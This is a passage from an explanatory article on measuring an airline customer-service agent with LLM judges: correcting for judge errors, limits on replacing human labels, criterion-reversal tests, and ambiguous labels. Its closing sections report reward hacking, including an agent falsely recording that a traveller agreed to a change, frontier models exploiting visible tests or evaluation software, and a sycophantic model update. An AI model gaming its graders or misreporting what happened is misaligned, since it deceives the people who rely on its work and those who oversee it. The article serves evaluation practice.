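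The best split of those labels between good and bad runs depends on the judge's mistakes. By Lee and colleagues' rule, about 75 of the 200 should be bad runs, whereas a random sample would contain about 46. The airline may look for extra bad runs, but it must not pick them because the judge marked them as failures. That would make the judge seem better at catching failures than it is.

The correction rests on these assumptions:

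- the human labels are right;
- the judge does better than chance, so that *q*₁ + *q*₀ is greater than 1;
- the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new runs as on the labelled ones.

The third assumption allows the share of good runs to change. If the agent's true pass rate falls from 77% to 60%, the formula still works as long as the judge recognises both good runs and bad runs as accurately as before. Lee and colleagues show that several other correction methods become biased in this case.

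The formula can fail when the mix of failures changes. Suppose two-thirds of the agent's failures are obvious, such as a missing identity check, and the judge catches 90% of those. The other third are subtle misreadings of the policy, and it catches 30% of those. Its specificity is 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 30% = 70%. A new version of the agent fails just as often, but two-thirds of its failures are subtle, so the specificity drops to 50%. The judge reports a pass rate of 85%, which the formula, still using 70%, corrects to 84%. The airline would think that its agent had improved from 77% to 84%, when the true pass rate is still 77%.

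*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an estimator that can use different error rates for different kinds of output. The airline could measure its judge's error rates separately for refunds, rebookings and other requests. But it can't predict which new kinds of failure an update will bring, so it needs some new human labels for each major version.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

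The airline could also use its human labels to estimate the agent's pass rate directly. If people grade 200 random runs and find that 77% are good, the margin of error is about 5.8 points either way. If the airline instead uses those 200 labels to correct the judge in the example, the estimate is slightly less precise, with a margin of about 6.2 points even if the judge grades an unlimited number of runs.

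Lee and colleagues found the same with real judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based on human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

The correction uses the labelled runs only to measure the judge's mistakes, and not to estimate what share of runs are good, so it still works when that share changes. If the labelled runs are a random sample of the traffic the airline wants to measure, the airline can use them for both. Dorner and colleagues study a method called prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's average score on all runs and adds the average of human score minus judge score on the labelled ones. With the best weighting, the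 margin in the example falls to about 4.3 points, the same as 376 human labels would give without a judge.

Dorner and colleagues also prove a limit on such savings. Let ρ be the correlation between the human and the judge's verdicts. Even with unlimited judged runs, a judge can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²).

They then show that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, so the factor is at most 2. For example, if the airline's agent handles 95% of requests correctly and the judge agrees with people on 93% of runs, the judge can't replace more than half of the human labels.

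The limit assumes pass/fail scores, random sampling, and an unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box. Dorner and colleagues expect larger savings when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when the evaluated model is weak. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, the limit for prediction-powered inference rises to 4. But savings can be small even when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the agent. In the airline example, the judge agrees with people on 89% of runs and the agent succeeds on 77%, yet the savings factor is only 1.9.

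In Dorner and colleagues' main experiments, on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the factor exceeded 2 only when the best models of the time judged a much weaker one. Those models are now old. The proof doesn't depend on the models' age, but a current judge may well agree with people more often than the agent succeeds, and then the limit doesn't apply. The limit also applies only to estimating a pass rate. A judge that saves few labels there can still save people a lot of reading by finding the traces they should look at.

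### Does the judge apply the criterion?

A judge might match human verdicts while making little use of the criterion, for instance by passing any answer that sounds competent. To test this, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, took 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by clinicians, and used the model Mistral-7B to rewrite the criteria to mean the opposite. The conversation and the answer stayed the same, so a judge that applied the criterion should have reversed its verdict.

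When a criterion was replaced with its opposite, the judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers from Gemma and 32.2% for answers from Llama. In 82.4% and 64.7% of cases, respectively, it marked the answer as violating both the criterion and its opposite.

Some of those verdicts may have been right. If "explains when the credit expires" is reversed to "gives a false expiry date", an answer that never mentions expiry satisfies neither. The researchers checked by hand that the meaning had been reversed in each pair, but this doesn't guarantee that every answer satisfies exactly one of the two.

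A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the criterion and changing the answer. Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge got both answers right in 37.7% of the 493 pairs, got both wrong in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. If the answers were as intended, the judge had a sensitivity of 59% and a specificity of 60%. The denominator in the correction formula is then only about 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the reported pass rate becomes an error of about five points in the corrected one.

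Bagaria and colleagues deny that limited model capacity is the cause, but they tested only one judge, a small model several generations behind current ones. It would be a mistake to apply the 16.8% and 32.2% to a current frontier model, or to an agent's traces, which the study didn't include. The method transfers much better than the figures. The airline can write pairs such as "the agent asked before changing the booking" and "the agent changed the booking without asking", choose traces in which the booking did change, and see whether its own judge reverses its verdict.

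### Judging long traces

Grading a trace is harder than grading one answer because the fact that decides the grade may be a single line in a tool result hundreds of lines earlier. The judges in TraceDance and Trace2Eval agreed with people only modestly beyond chance, but neither study shows how much of the disagreement was due to the length of the traces.

Tests of newer judges often use shorter material. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in March and April 2026, but it had them choose the better of two answers with their built-in reasoning switched off. A judge that reads a long trace with its reasoning switched on may perform quite differently.

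Rao and Callison-Burch came closer to the airline's problem when they graded the reports of three research agents that search the literature over many steps. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, agreed on 78.5% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.53. Both ranked Google's agent first and OpenAI's second. The gap was statistically significant with Claude as the judge (*p* = 0.003) but not with Gemini (*p* = 0.219), so an evaluator using only one judge could have found a significant gap or not, depending on the judge. However, the judges graded only the finished reports, not the steps that led to them.

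A judge can also give different verdicts on the same item. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items in one set of tests, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Taking the majority of several verdicts reduces this inconsistency, but it doesn't help when the judge misreads the same line every time. It also costs more, and in another of the paper's tests, 1,802 judge calls already cost more than twice as much as the work they graded.

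A judge's accuracy also depends on what it can see. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) contrasts judges that receive fixed material with judges that check evidence for themselves. If the airline's judge sees only the conversation, it can't tell whether a promised refund went through. A judge that can query the booking database can find out, but it is then an agent too and may query the wrong booking.

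The airline can measure how trace length affects the judge. It could take long traces that human graders have passed, remove the identity check from some, and add an unauthorised change near the beginning, middle or end of others. If the judge catches the late changes but misses the early ones, the airline should have it grade the trace in parts or use code for that criterion.

### When more than one verdict is reasonable

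All these checks treat the human label as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. But two experienced clerks may disagree about the traveller's credit without either having made a mistake, and a single clerk may find both verdicts defensible.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when evaluators make people choose one label even though they find more than one reasonable. People and LLM judges may resolve the same doubt differently. For example, if either verdict is reasonable for 20 of 100 traces, people who have to choose one might pass all 20, while an LLM judge might fail some of them.

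| Traces | Forced human label | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 clearly good | Pass | Passes all 60 | Passes all 60 |
| 20 clearly bad | Fail | Fails 15, passes 5 | Fails all 20 |
| 20 where either verdict is reasonable | Pass | Passes all 20 | Fails all 20 |
| Agreement with the forced label | | 95% | 80% |
| Verdicts that people consider reasonable | | 95% | 100% |

Going by the forced labels, the airline would choose Judge A, even though it passes a quarter of the clear failures. Judge B made no mistakes, but it resolved the doubtful cases differently from the labels.

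Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters for a "response set", meaning every label they consider reasonable. They prove that forcing raters to pick one option can't reveal these sets unless the options cover every combination of labels, for example by including "either verdict is reasonable". In the conference version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers 11 rating tasks and 9 models, judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

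In one task, rating whether comments were toxic, Mistral Small was the best of eight judges by response sets but second worst by forced labels. The response-set ranking depends on an estimate, because the raters in this dataset had given only single labels. In an earlier analysis with five judges, Guerdan and colleagues varied the probability that someone who hadn't called a comment toxic would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge when this probability was 20% or less, and Mistral Small was best only from 30%. The argument against forced labels is sound, but how much harm they do depends on how often raters would accept a second answer.

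The remedy doesn't require more ratings. In the researchers' simulations, one rating per item with a complete set of options worked as well for choosing a judge as three ratings per item with an incomplete set. The airline could add an "either" option for its clerks and ask them to name the clause behind each verdict, which would help separate real ambiguity from a misread rule. If clerks then find 77% of runs clearly acceptable, 15% clearly wrong and 8% doubtful, the airline can report a pass rate between 77% and 85% until the policy's owner decides the doubtful cases. It can also calculate the correction for judge error twice, counting the doubtful runs first as passes and then as failures.

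### Optimising an agent against the criteria

A judge that is accurate enough to measure an agent may become inaccurate once developers use its scores to improve the agent, because training also rewards failures that the judge wrongly passes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which states that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

The airline's judge fails 70% of bad runs. Suppose training leaves the agent's true pass rate at 77% but makes all its remaining failures ones that the judge misses, such as writing that the traveller agreed to a change when they didn't. The judge's pass rate would rise from 80% to 96%. Correcting that rate with the old error rates gives an estimate above 100%, which at least shows that something has changed. A smaller shift would give a believable estimate, which the airline would probably accept.

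Using a judge to choose among an agent's answers can lead to bad choices even when no training is involved, as the title of *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) suggests. Suppose the agent drafts several replies and sends one that the judge passes, and the judge's error rates are the same on easy and hard requests. On easy requests, which the agent gets right 90% of the time, 97% of the passed replies are good. On hard requests, which it gets right 20% of the time, 44% are. An overall agreement figure based mostly on easy requests would hide this drop.

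There is evidence that scores can rise without better behaviour. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) review 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and conclude that benchmark scores and reward signals can improve while the qualities they stand for remain uncertain. They cite a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on frontier models that exploited visible tests or the evaluation software instead of completing the task. These cases don't show how often this happens. Another example is OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which looked good in automatic tests and a user trial but was sycophantic.

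Optimising against derived criteria can also work. When Zhu and colleagues tuned an agent's instructions using only AutoLibra's metrics, the agent also won its puzzle game more often on new tasks. This is good evidence of real improvement because winning was a held-out criterion, determined by the game rather than the judge.

Having people grade the work again can reveal a false gain, but it works best if they also grade some unchanged items. In Zhang, Wang and Chen's study of research ideas, ratings seemed to improve in the second round, and the improvement disappeared only after a correction based on an idea that appeared in both rounds.

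A separate grader is another possible safeguard. In some experiments in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's feedback guides revisions and a separate checker scores the results, although no person audited the scoring. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that self-improving agents need deterministic checks, meaning ordinary code that always gives the same verdict on the same result. Its evidence is limited because all the agents and judges came from one model family, and because people scored only 15 of its 54 code-quality cases and a model labelled the rest.

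These experiments don't show how much protection each safeguard provides, but the airline can combine them with little extra work. It could train on some criteria and hold back others, such as whether clerks later had to reverse the agent's decision. After each round of training, it should collect new traces, have people grade a random sample of them along with a few old traces, and measure the judge's error rates again. If the judge's pass rate has risen but the human graders' pass rate hasn't, the developers should stop training against that judge and read the runs that the judge passed but people failed.
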